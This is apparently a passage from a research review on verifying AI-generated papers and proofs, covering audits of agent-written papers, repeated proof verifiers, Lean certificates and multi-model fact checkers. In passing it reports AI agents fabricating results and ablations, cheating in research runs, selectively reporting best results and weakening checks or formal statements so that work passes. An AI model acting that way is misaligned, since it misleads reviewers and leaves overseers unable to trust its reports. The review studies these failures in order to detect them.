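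In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in its files, so a simple search would have accepted the claim. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the program did not certify the claim. The human annotators also judged that the number came from the wrong source.

Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified, or 92 per cent, but it certified only about 23 per cent of all the claims. Of the uncertified claims, annotators could trace 57 per cent in one sample and 72 per cent in another. Blocking every uncertified claim would therefore remove more traceable numbers than untraceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending these claims to a person instead. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the traceable numbers than the program did, but also about three times as many misattributed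 ones.

They also checked the figure of 114 failures by having a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 running in different software, regrade 30 submissions. It passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, but ranked the groups of developers in the same order. If it were equally lenient across the whole set, about 93 of the 135 papers would still fail.

### From an audit to a gate

These audits are good evidence that a verifier for research papers needs the code and the logs. It also needs the runs left out of the paper, because reporting can be selective even when every number is true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each data set, and barely disclosed the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed out-of-scope selection.

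Someone other than the writing agent should also control those records. The program in *Beyond fabrication* doesn't use the agent's notes and accepts only result files, but an agent that writes the code can make the code print any number. In Jr. AI Scientist, the coding agent can't run its own programs, so the result files come from a real run, though the code behind them could still be wrong.

It is less certain how much such a verifier would improve the finished papers, because Luo, Lee and Alfaqeeh and their colleagues all ran their audits after the agents had stopped writing. *ResearchGym* (2026) also used a separate agent to check research runs for cheating after they had ended. Manual review confirmed cheating in every run that the checking agent flagged, but it may have missed other cases. Miyai and colleagues changed the loop itself, but they give no figures for how much fabrication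 remained.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results when their experiments didn't support those claims. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents misrepresent their work.

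A direct test would run the same research tasks with and without a separate verifier that reads the code, logs and discarded runs, and then have people count the unsupported claims in the finished papers. It should also vary whether the writing agent can order another experiment. In the Jr. AI Scientist episode, a verifier could have blocked the invented ablations, but the writing agent would still have had no way to provide the real ones the reviewer wanted. If the agent could have sent the request back to the experiment stage, it could have answered the reviewer with a real ablation.

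## Mathematical proofs checked until they pass repeatedly

A mathematical proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it, apart from the known results it cites. In principle, a verifier that sees only the text could catch nearly every error, whereas checking a research paper also requires the code and logs from its experiments. Language models still overlook some errors in proofs, and one response is to run the verifier several times and accept a proof only if it passes every time.

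### The Olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems that each require a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for the 2025 problems. (This is not the Huang who led the 2023 work on self-correction.) A single model acts as both generator and verifier, under different prompts and without web search, code or other tools. The loop has six steps:

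1. The generator writes a solution. Its prompt treats a right answer with faulty reasoning as a failure, and asks for partial results it can prove if it has no complete solution.
2. The generator reviews its own draft and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier checks the solution line by line and writes a report listing every problem it finds.
4. The model reviews the report and deletes any objection that is itself mistaken. This step is optional.
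5. The generator revises the solution using the report, and the solution goes back to step 3.
6. The loop accepts or rejects the solution.

The verifier classifies each error it finds in a proof as a *critical error* or a *justification gap*, and it must not repair either. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof, such as the claim that $A > B$ and $C > D$ imply $A - C > B - D$. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on it and checks the rest. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion is true and continues checking.

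Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes all five runs of the verifier. They reject it if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing across rounds. Minor gaps are harder to define, because readers disagree about whether an argument has a gap or is just concise. If the generator disagrees with an objection, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so that the verifier won't misread it. Human authors do the same with referees, though better wording can also make a reader miss a wrong step.

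### Results against the models alone

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang compare this with an evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on recent competitions. In that evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked its best for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 per cent, Grok-4 21.4 and GPT-5 38.1. The paper reports the pipeline's accuracy as 85.7 per cent, although five out of six is 83.3. The higher figure would fit one mark for the unsolved problem, since each Olympiad problem carries seven marks and 36 out of 42 is 85.7 per cent.

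MathArena ran Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The pipeline scored 94.5 per cent, which would have placed it third among 434 participants. The model by itself scored 57.7 per cent, which would have placed it 92nd. This is a comparison closer to single attempts, and it is also the better evidence, because outsiders ran the test and the competition took place after Huang and Yang released the code.

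The gain does not isolate the verifier's contribution, although Huang and Yang write that it isolates the contribution of their pipeline. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens (pieces of words) per request, and the first step nearly always used them all. Step 2 gave the model up to 32,768 more, and the solutions improved noticeably in that step, before the verifier had read anything. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure "some number of times" per problem, so nobody can tell how its total computation compares with that of 32 attempts. The 2023 objection to multi-agent debate, that it should be compared with a method that generates the same number of responses, applies here too.

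In the earliest Gemini runs, the prompts for two problems included general hints to use induction and analytic geometry, respectively. Later runs solved both without hints but used more computation. No model solved the sixth problem, which asks for the smallest number of tiles that cover a grid in a certain way. Gemini's output correctly showed that 4,048 tiles are enough, but its argument that no smaller number would work relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to one side of the uncovered squares.

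### What five passes are worth

Huang and Yang report from long use that their verifier seldom misses a critical error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed. They did not measure how often it is wrong. The second claim holds only if the verifier's mistakes vary from one run to the next.

Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad proofs and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. If its mistakes in each run are independent, the chances of passing five times are

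$$0.1^5 = 0.00001 \quad \text{for a bad proof}, \qquad 0.9^5 \approx 0.59 \quad \text{for a good one.}$$

Suppose a verifier passes 10 per cent of bad proofs and 90 per cent of good ones. If its mistakes are independent, requiring five passes in a row would let through 1 bad proof in 100,000 and 59 per cent of the good ones. The other good proofs go back to the generator and may pass later, although each needless revision could spoil them. But if the verifier makes the same mistakes every time, the last four checks add nothing.

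Most verifiers probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because some errors are easier to see than others. Let $q$ be the chance that a particular bad proof passes one check, and suppose repeated checks of that proof are independent. The share of all bad proofs that pass $k$ checks is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q^k] \geq \left(\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^k$$

For two or more independent checks, the share of bad proofs that pass them all equals the single-check pass rate raised to the number of checks only if every bad proof is equally likely to pass. Suppose 5 per cent of bad proofs contain an error that the verifier never detects, and the rest each have a 5.3 per cent chance of passing a check. One check lets through about 10 per cent of bad proofs, while five or even fifty checks still let through about 5 per cent.

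The table applies these assumptions to 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are good. In the last row, the false rejections are independent.

| Checks and mistakes | Bad proofs accepted | Good proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Five checks, independent mistakes | 0.009 | 59 | 99.98% |
| Five checks, the same mistakes each time | 90 | 90 | 50% |
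| Five checks, 5% of bad proofs always pass | 45 | 59 | 57% |

Cai and colleagues also argue, more generally, that more sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged. Huang and Yang's five checks use the same model and prompt. For Gemini and Grok-4, they also use a low temperature of 0.1, which makes a model stick more closely to its most probable wording and should make the five reports more alike. Huang and Yang propose using several models as a next step, since one may catch an error that another misses.

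### Aletheia and the option of giving up

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research mathematics. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an agent that generates, verifies and revises solutions in ordinary mathematical language. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends more computation on reasoning, and can search the web.

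In Luong and Mirrokni's *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (2026), the verifier can accept a solution as correct, send it to a separate reviser for minor fixes, or reject it as critically flawed, in which case the generator starts again. Huang and Yang's generator instead tries to repair even critical errors. Starting again takes more computation, but it may avoid a series of patches that make a broken argument look sound without fixing it.

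Aletheia can also stop and report "No solution found", which the Composer in Waites's writing system could not do. The message falls short of an honest refusal because it doesn't explain what went wrong, but it saves people from reading a bad proof. Luong and Mirrokni report that this made researchers' work more efficient.

### 700 open Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website collects the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 problems that the site listed as open. It proposed answers to 212, and a first round of human checking picked out 27 of these as worth closer study. The graders could reach a verdict on 200 of the 212 answers and found the other 12 ambiguous.

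| Stage | Number | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Candidate answers | 212 | |
| Answers that graders could settle | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

An answer was technically correct if it was valid under some interpretation of the problem, and meaningful if it also answered the question Erdős had intended. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 were not meaningful.

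The verifier's rate of false acceptance can't be calculated from the 68.5 per cent without knowing how many bad candidates it rejected. When nearly every attempt at a hard problem fails, even a decent verifier will pass more bad proofs than good ones. Still, the count of 137 is hard to explain if the verifier's mistakes are independent from one check to the next. If each of five independent checks wrongly passed 10 per cent of bad candidates, it would take about 13.7 million bad candidates for 137 to pass all five, or nearly 20,000 for each of the 700 problems. If the verifier made the same mistakes every time, 1,370 would be enough, about two per problem. The five passes come from Huang and Yang and the error rate is invented, so these figures only indicate the scale.

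Answers that passed grading also contained errors the verifier had missed. For problem 652, about distances between points in the plane, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the graders could not find. A similar theorem appears in a 1998 paper with different exponents, and the argument worked once people corrected the exponents. Web search did not prevent this error, although Luong and Mirrokni credit it with preventing spurious citations. For problem 1040, Aletheia answered one of two questions correctly. For the other, it relied on a published result that requires assumptions the problem does not make.

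The results also had to be checked for originality. Feng and colleagues list 13 problems that the work addressed and count eight as already solved in the literature. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument without citing it. A revision of 5 February 2026 reclassified one result as a rediscovery and left five apparently new solutions. Luong and Mirrokni's list, six days later, has four. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

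### Two versions on ten new problems

Later versions of Aletheia did much better on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had met in their own research and released in February 2026 before publishing the answers. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions, A and B, on different Gemini models. Both versions proposed answers to the same six problems and returned nothing usable for the other four. Experts judged 9 of the 12 answers correct, four from A and five from B, though they disagreed about one. The headline result of six out of ten counts only the better answer to each problem, and the team used its own expertise in choosing between them.

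Gemini 3 Deep Think had also reviewed each answer under a new prompt. It rejected one submission outright, on a seventh problem, sent two answers back for repair, and approved the other ten unchanged. Eight of those ten were correct. Version A's answer to problem 7 was one of the two sent back. The revised version still assumed, without justification, that a certain count attached to a geometric space had to be even, and the experts called it critically flawed. The official comments on the problem mention the same fallacy, so the mistake is evidently easy to make.

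In the other two failures, version B read a term in problem 5 in an outdated sense, and version A gave an inadequate answer to problem 8. Five of seven experts accepted version B's answer to problem 8. None of the seven found an outright error, but they disagreed about how much detail a publishable proof needs. Huang and Yang found the same vague boundary between a gap and a concise argument.

People also accept flawed proofs. OpenAI first reported that an unreleased model had solved six FirstProof problems, with people helping to select the best outputs. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI lowered the count to five after the solution to problem 2 turned out to be flawed.

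### Shared mistakes or fresh ones

Judging by its record, Aletheia's verifier seems more likely to repeat its mistakes than to make new ones each time. This is clearest when the generator and the verifier misread a problem in the same way, because the proof will then pass however often the verifier checks it. This kind of failure accounts for 50 of the 63 technically correct Erdős answers. The error in problem 7 remained after checks by Aletheia's own verifier, a further check and a repair.

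The competition results fit both accounts, so they don't show that the mistakes are independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7 per cent without the pipeline. If about 58 per cent of its solutions were right, a single check that misjudged 10 per cent of the right solutions and 10 per cent of the wrong ones would accept a set that was 93 per cent right. An unreliable verifier looks dependable when good proofs are common, but it does badly on research problems, where they are rare.

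Repetition still removes errors that a verifier catches on some readings and misses on others, as Huang and Yang observed. Running one verifier fifty times on each of a few hundred expert-marked proofs would show how many errors are of this kind. Until someone does this, changing the verifier seems a better use of money than a sixth pass. On FirstProof, versions A and B failed on different problems, and they did not both fail on any of the six. Developers can also train a verifier specifically for proofs, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), although a trained verifier can also consistently miss certain errors. Letting the generator resubmit after each rejection gives bad proofs more chances to pass, as well as good ones.

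### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs. The author writes the statement and the argument as code in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. The kernel gives the same result every time, so running it five times adds nothing. It would wrongly accept a proof only if it had a bug or an axiom was faulty.

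Translating proofs into code used to be the hard part, and in 2026 language models took over much of that work. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think wrote an informal proof of a result in mathematical physics, and Claude Code used it as the plan for about 10,000 lines of Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. To do so, it proved 258 lemmas and theorems without using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. One of the problems was number 1051, which Aletheia had solved on its own. One lemma in Aletheia's original text had wrong strict inequalities, an error that a reader could easily miss but Lean's kernel would have rejected.

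OpenAI has also used Lean for new results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the company published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates. A larger release contained 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, which suggests that models can produce proofs faster than people or programs are checking them.

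A Lean certificate settles whether the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not settle whether that statement says what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about sets of points in which no three lie on a line, and writes the condition as

$$\text{for all } p, q, r \in S, \text{ the points } p, q, r \text{ do not lie on a line.}$$

This omits the requirement that $p$, $q$ and $r$ be different points. If they are all the same point, they lie on a line, so no non-empty set meets the condition. Any claim about non-empty sets that meet it is therefore vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

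A statement can also be wrong before anyone formalises it. A stronger version of Erdős problem 75 is to find an infinite network of points with certain properties, but Bloom's website had left out a limit on how many points the network may have. Aletheia answered the question as posted. Its proof worked after people repaired one invalid step, but the network was larger than the limit allows. Even a valid Lean proof of the posted statement would not have answered the intended question.

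The Erdős grading gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers and kept the 63 that were technically correct. If the formal statements had repeated the same misreadings, only 13 of those 63 would have answered the questions Erdős asked.

A model that writes both the statement and the proof can make a hard proof easier by weakening the statement, much as models weakened software checks that they could not get right. It is safer for other people to fix the statement in advance. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open benchmark of conjectures in formal language, allows this because anyone can inspect a statement before a system tries to prove it. Someone still has to read the statements, but that is far less work than reading the proofs. To check the work in *LeanMarathon*, a mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel has to compare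 only seven formal theorems, and the definitions they use, with the original papers. Lean checks the proofs of all 258 results.

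## Experiments that change the checker or its feedback

Lean can check a proof step by step because the proof already consists of separate formal steps. A council brief has no such structure, so many verifiers first split the text into *atomic claims*, single statements that the evidence either supports or doesn't. Researchers can then compare checkers by counting how many unsupported claims each one catches in the same text.

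### Splitting a text into claims

Suppose the library brief says: "The Sunday trial began in April, raised visits by 34 per cent and cost £18,000." A verifier with the council's folder might split the sentence like this:

| Claim | Evidence in the folder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library's Sunday trial began in April | The minutes record the first Sunday opening on 2 April | Supported |
| Visits to the library rose by 34 per cent during the trial | No attendance figures | Unsupported |
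| The Sunday trial cost £18,000 | The budget lists £11,000 for staff and £7,000 for heating | Supported |

Each claim repeats enough context to be understood on its own, since nobody can check "raised visits by 34 per cent" without knowing which visits rose. Splitting the sentence into claims also gives the generator better feedback, because it shows that two parts of the sentence can stay.

However, some of the meaning can get lost. The original sentence says that the trial *raised* visits. If the folder showed a 34 per cent rise, the second claim in the table would pass even if a new bus route had caused the rise. To catch that error, the verifier would have to check a fourth claim, that the trial caused the rise.

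The verifier also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Waites's Corroborator blocks a draft over a single unsupported claim. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a more forgiving verifier. Their system searches a collection of documents for findings that nobody has asked about, and its verifier gives each claim in a finding a score $v_i$ of 1 or 0 and takes the average:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

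The library sentence would score 0.67. A finding passes if its score exceeds a set minimum, so true claims can make up for a false one. A finding with 20 claims, one of them an invented number, would score 0.95.

An inference can pass verification along with the facts behind it, as happened in a run that Jia and colleagues publish in summary. The finding was that hiring more health and care workers would help economies cope with automation. The verifier checked five facts, including a shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030, and gave the finding 8 out of 10. The finding passed even though the verifier flagged one conclusion, about cushioning the fall in labour's share of income, as an inference that nobody had modelled.

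### Two copies or two different models

*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a second agent helps with three separate jobs: detecting summary sentences that the source document doesn't support, criticising them, and repairing them. The experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models now. In the paired conditions, two agents answered, read each other's answers and could change their own, for up to ten rounds. Some pairs were two copies of one model, and others had one of each. The same-model pairs are a useful control because they show the effect of adding a second agent without adding a different model.

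For the detection test, human annotators marked the unsupported sentences in summaries of media interviews and public meetings. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50. It is the average of the share of supported sentences a detector passes and the share of unsupported sentences it catches.

| Detector | Interviews (324 sentences) | Meetings (328 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
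| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two copies of Claude | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| One of each | 74.3 | 80.2 |

Adding a second copy of the same model barely changed the score on the interviews and slightly lowered it on the meetings. The mixed pair beat Claude alone by 1.6 and 2.5 points. Either gain could be due to chance because there were so few sentences, but the mixed pair scored higher both times.

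Finding the wrong sentences was harder than identifying the errors in them. When a single Claude received human labels marking which sentences were wrong, its critique named the same error as the annotator's in 98.5 per cent of cases. When the critics relied on the mixed detector, the rate fell to between 67 and 70 per cent, whichever models wrote the critiques. In about 29 per cent of cases, the pipeline reported no error. That share was nearly the same for every critic, so the detector had probably missed those sentences.

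For criticism and repair, the format of the discussion mattered more than mixing the models, which didn't produce the best result. When the agents chose the best of several finished critiques, between 68.3 and 69.5 per cent matched the human's, compared with between 62.1 and 67.5 per cent when they rewrote their critiques after reading each other's.

Wan and colleagues then combined the best arrangement for each job: the mixed pair for detection, two copies of Claude for criticism and two of GPT-4o for repair. They scored the revised summaries with MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a sentence. Replacing a single GPT-4o that did all three jobs with this combination raised the score from 79.2 to 82.4 on interviews, from 86.6 to 87.4 on meetings and from 80.5 to 81.5 on a set of summaries not used for tuning.

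We can safely credit little of this gain to mixing models, because the combination changed several other things too. A simpler pipeline, with a detector and one GPT-4o repairing the text, allows a cleaner comparison. Replacing its single Claude detector with the mixed pair raised the interview score from 77.4 to 77.8. GPT-4 also rated the revised interview summaries, and gave both the full combination and the single GPT-4o an average of 4.4 out of 5.

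### Errors that checkers share

A different model can help where a second copy doesn't, even if it is no more accurate. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share $m$ of unsupported claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of unsupported claims and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of those claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 the share is 12 per cent, and with a correlation of 1 it is 20 per cent, so the second checker adds nothing. Wan and colleagues didn't report this correlation, but their detection results are what one would expect if GPT-4o and Claude missed somewhat different sentences.

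Checkers with different weaknesses also raise more false alarms if either can block a draft. Suppose each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of supported claims. Two checkers that make identical mistakes would together reject 10 per cent, while two with unrelated mistakes would reject 19 per cent. The second pair may not improve a loop that pushes its generator to cut true claims. Wan and colleagues' agents avoided this problem by discussing each sentence until they agreed or ran out of rounds.

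Copies of one model can still catch each other's errors when their answers vary from run to run. Watts and Sokol tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. After the model answered a mathematics problem, a scripted user insisted on a plausible wrong answer, and the model's reply was wrong 62 times out of 100. Copies of GPT-4o-mini then saw the problem and the final answer, and each voted on whether to accept it. If too few approved, the generator started again without feedback.

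A single checker approved 72.9 per cent of right answers and 20.6 per cent of wrong ones. Watts and Sokol ran the system with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 answers, of which 15.6 per cent were wrong. Each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. They write that four of the six checkers had to approve an answer, but their formula gives the published predictions only with a threshold of three. In a similar test, a GPT-3.5 customer-service bot revealed a secret password in 22 per cent of replies (11 of 50), and checking cut the rate to 3.2 per cent.

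Some wrong answers won approval more often than others, which limits how much extra voters can help. Watts and Sokol estimate from each answer's approval rate that cutting the failure rate in the mathematics test tenfold would add 9.9 times the cost of an unchecked answer. If all wrong answers had been equally convincing, it would have added 3.8 times that cost. If voters approve some wrong answer more often than any right one, adding voters can't make failures arbitrarily rare. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can rule this out when there are so many possible answers.

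The voters had the same weights as the generator but did not see its conversation, so they never read the user's insistence on the wrong answer, which had misled the generator. Not reading it probably helped them, but the experiment had no comparison group of voters who had read it.

### Judges from other model families

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, checked their model judge against people and other models. The judge, a copy of Llama 3.1, scored the results of a pipeline of three agents that also ran on Llama 3.1. The first agent answered a question under instructions to sound confident, supply specific details and avoid disclaimers. The second rewrote unsupported claims, and the third produced the final text.

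Of the 310 prompts, 93 asked about things that Gosmar and Dahl had invented, such as a 2017 Geneva Protocol that legalised predictive sentencing, so the correct response was clear in advance. Three annotators labelled the final responses without seeing the model's scores. By majority vote, 10 of the 93 responses still treated the invented item as real, 60 per cent denied that it existed or said that they couldn't verify it, and 29 per cent discussed the topic without mentioning the item.

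The annotators often disagreed, and the share of responses each judged to have accepted the invention ranged from 6.5 to 19.4 per cent. They labelled only the final responses, so the 10 failures don't show how many others the two reviewing agents prevented.

Gosmar and Dahl then had other models score the same texts under rewritten instructions. The score measures how clearly a response presents the item as unreal or uncertain, and the new instructions described what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 looked like. The new judges saw one response at a time, with no sign of which agent had written it. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking followed the human labels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

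| Judge | Instructions | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewritten | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Rewritten | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Rewritten | 0.77 |

New instructions improved agreement by 0.12 without changing the model. Switching from Llama to Gemma added another 0.17, but Gemma was also the largest of the three models. Qwen, which is also from a different family but is about the same size as Llama, did only 0.03 better. If the change of family explained the improvement, Qwen should have gained more, so the results fit better with Gemma being a more capable judge.

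The original judge's main weakness was that it overrated responses that said nothing about the invented item. It gave them 0.74 on average, close to the 0.95 it gave to outright denials. Gemma gave them 0.18 and Qwen 0.07. A generator working for the original judge could have raised its score by avoiding any mention of the item.

Changing the judge also changed whether the pipeline appeared to help. On the invented items, all three judges in the table's main comparison (the original Llama judge, Gemma and Qwen) rated the final responses clearer than the first ones. On the 217 more realistic questions, the original judge's scores rose by 0.13, while Gemma's and Qwen's fell by 0.11 and 0.08. There are no human labels for those questions, so it isn't clear which judge was right. A developer with only the original judge's scores would have concluded that the pipeline helped with both kinds of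 question.

### Looking up the evidence

A checker that reads sources can find errors it would miss if it relied on its own knowledge, as long as it finds the right passage. Nomad's verifier has the same search tools as the *explorer*, the agent that generates findings. The verifier receives the finished statement with the citations removed and can't see the explorer's reasoning or searches. It therefore has to look for the evidence itself, and can't pass a claim just because a citation follows it. If it runs out of turns before settling a claim, the claim scores 0.

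A failed finding goes back to the explorer with comments on each claim. If no version passes within the allowed number of rounds, the system returns nothing. A writing agent later expands a passing finding into a report using the explorer's full history, but the verifier doesn't check the added text. Another agent then repairs the citations and can remove unsupported claims, though its instructions also allow it to leave them in without a citation.

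Jia and colleagues chose verifier models that rarely make things up, even if they were weaker at reasoning. When they tried verifiers of different sizes and families, the quality and diversity of the reports stayed broadly stable. They measured trustworthiness by comparing claims and numbers with the cited sources. It depended more on the verifier when the system started from a research goal alone than when it had a collection of documents. This may be because a verifier searching the open web has to pick out reliable sources, while someone has already chosen the documents in a collection.

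In *MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Skeptic questions a draft answer, a Responder defends it, and a Researcher checks the disputed facts from the model's own knowledge, without consulting sources. A Judge then accepts the draft, sends it back or orders a new plan. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, for up to three rounds.

Yao and colleagues also ran the system with a single round, on 300 questions from each test set. Accuracy fell from 82.0 to 76.7 per cent on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, and from 90.0 to 87.0 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Further rounds therefore helped without any outside evidence, unlike in the 2023 experiments on self-correction. But they also used more computation, and Yao and colleagues did not compare the system with a vote over the same number of answers.

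Relying on the model's internal knowledge carries a risk in this design because the system keeps facts the Researcher has confirmed, even when the Judge orders a new plan. If the Researcher confirms something false, the next draft starts with the error already marked as verified.

Yao and colleagues don't test a Researcher that can look things up. The closest comparison is still the 2023 experiment by Gou and colleagues, in which ChatGPT improved more on factual questions with a search engine than without one.

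Requiring a quotation is another way to tie a checker to its sources. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, which judges research hypotheses against published papers. Every claim it marks as supported must come with a 120-character passage copied from an abstract. A separate classifier then estimates whether the passage implies the claim.

The quotations made the claims easier to audit, but the test didn't show that the claims were more accurate. By Eze's measure, 21.7 per cent of the supported claims were hallucinated, compared with 25.9 per cent for a single critic reviewing its own work, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.61$). The classifier's average estimates were almost identical, at 0.338 and 0.340. Eze suggests that the claims summarise a paper's conclusions, which a short passage can't fully express. If so, the classifier would reject some sound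 claims.

VerifyAgent also gives copies of one model opposing roles. An Advocate looks for support, a Skeptic looks for problems, and an Arbitrator decides. Their arguments overlapped less than those of agents with identical prompts, and they marked 22.0 per cent of claims as contested, compared with 15.4 per cent for the identically prompted agents. But the single critic marked 20.1 per cent, and Eze had no reference answers for the 40 hypotheses, so the additional disputes may not have been justified.

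### When to stop

Instead of stopping after a fixed number of rounds or at a high score, VerifyAgent stops when its conclusions stop changing. It keeps a list of claims, each with a confidence level and one of four labels: supported, contested, refuted or unknown. Let $B_t$ be the list before a round and $B_{t+1}$ the list after it. The change is

$$\Delta B_t = \frac{m_t}{\max(|B_t|, |B_{t+1}|)}$$

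where $m_t$ is the number of claims whose label changed or whose confidence moved by more than 0.10. The loop stops when $\Delta B_t$ is below 0.10. With ten claims on the list, one changed label is enough for another round.

Eze compared this rule with fixed limits of one and three rounds, using the 40 hypotheses and DeepSeek-R1-32B. A run counted as stopping too early if more than 30 per cent of its claims were still unresolved.

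| Rule | Average rounds | Model calls per run | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when little changes | 1.05 | 8.28 | 77.5% |
| One round | 1.00 | 8.00 | 87.5% |
| Three rounds | 2.92 | 19.52 | 85.0% |

The rule used fewer than half as many calls as three fixed rounds, but so did stopping after one round. The experiment was also a limited test of the rule, because VerifyAgent asks a researcher for clarification after each debate, and here the answer was always that there was no further context. In 36 of the 40 runs, nothing on the list changed in the first round, so the loop stopped. This shows that the rule can stop the loop when a round adds nothing new. A real test would need useful answers in some runs, to show whether the loop continues in those.

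The formula can also miss important changes because it matches claims by their exact wording and counts only changes to matched claims. If the system dropped three of its ten claims and left the others unchanged, $\Delta B_t$ would be zero. If it reworded a disputed claim, the new version would not match the old one, so the change would not count. Eze acknowledges both problems. A list of claims can also be stable but wrong, particularly when all the agents share a mistake.

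Stopping when little changes does at least avoid the bias towards generous scores that makes the gain in Waites's projects hard to interpret.

There is no evidence that one number of rounds suits every loop. Yao and colleagues' system lost accuracy when it was limited to one round, but in the Llama pipeline nearly 98 per cent of the improvement in the combined score came from the first reviewer. The second reviewer added almost nothing overall and, as measured by the original judge, brought back most of the unverified factual claims that the first had removed. Each system would need its own test of whether another round is worth running.

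### Whether the generator uses the feedback

A correct critique helps only if the generator acts on it, and models can differ in how well they do so. In a repair test by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude revised the same summaries using critiques from the same source. The original summaries scored 78.3 on MiniCheck, GPT-4o's revisions scored 84.6, and Claude's scored 82.8. Yet Claude was the better critic when it knew which sentences were wrong.

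Further discussion undid much of the improvement for Claude. When two copies of Claude read each other's revisions and rewrote their own, the score fell to 79.1, barely above that of the original summaries. Two copies of GPT-4o reached 85.2 with the same procedure. The critiques hadn't changed, so the extra rewriting caused Claude's drop.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested much more favourable conditions, in which the critic had access to the correct answer. The critic explained what was wrong with a model's attempt, and the model tried again. Even with this feedback, the models left some of their errors uncorrected. Making their answers more varied and telling them to avoid earlier wrong answers helped, but did not eliminate the errors. The generator therefore limits how much a better critic can help.

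However, training a generator simply to obey feedback would be a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' coding experiments, models abandoned correct programs because one faulty test had failed. A good generator corrects its errors when the feedback is right and keeps its answer when the feedback is wrong. An experiment needs both kinds of feedback to measure this ability.

Watts and Sokol's system discards a rejected answer and starts again. The generator receives no feedback, so it can't resist it or learn from it how to satisfy the checker. This works when good answers are reasonably common. About 38 per cent of the replies to their mathematics problem were right, and the system generated 2.4 replies for each one it accepted. If only one reply in a thousand were good, restarting would take a great deal of computation, and a specific critique might be the only practical way to get one. In Waites's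 search-transcript case, the refusal came after comments on three drafts, and nobody knows how often the Composer would have produced it without them.

### Hiding the sources from the critic

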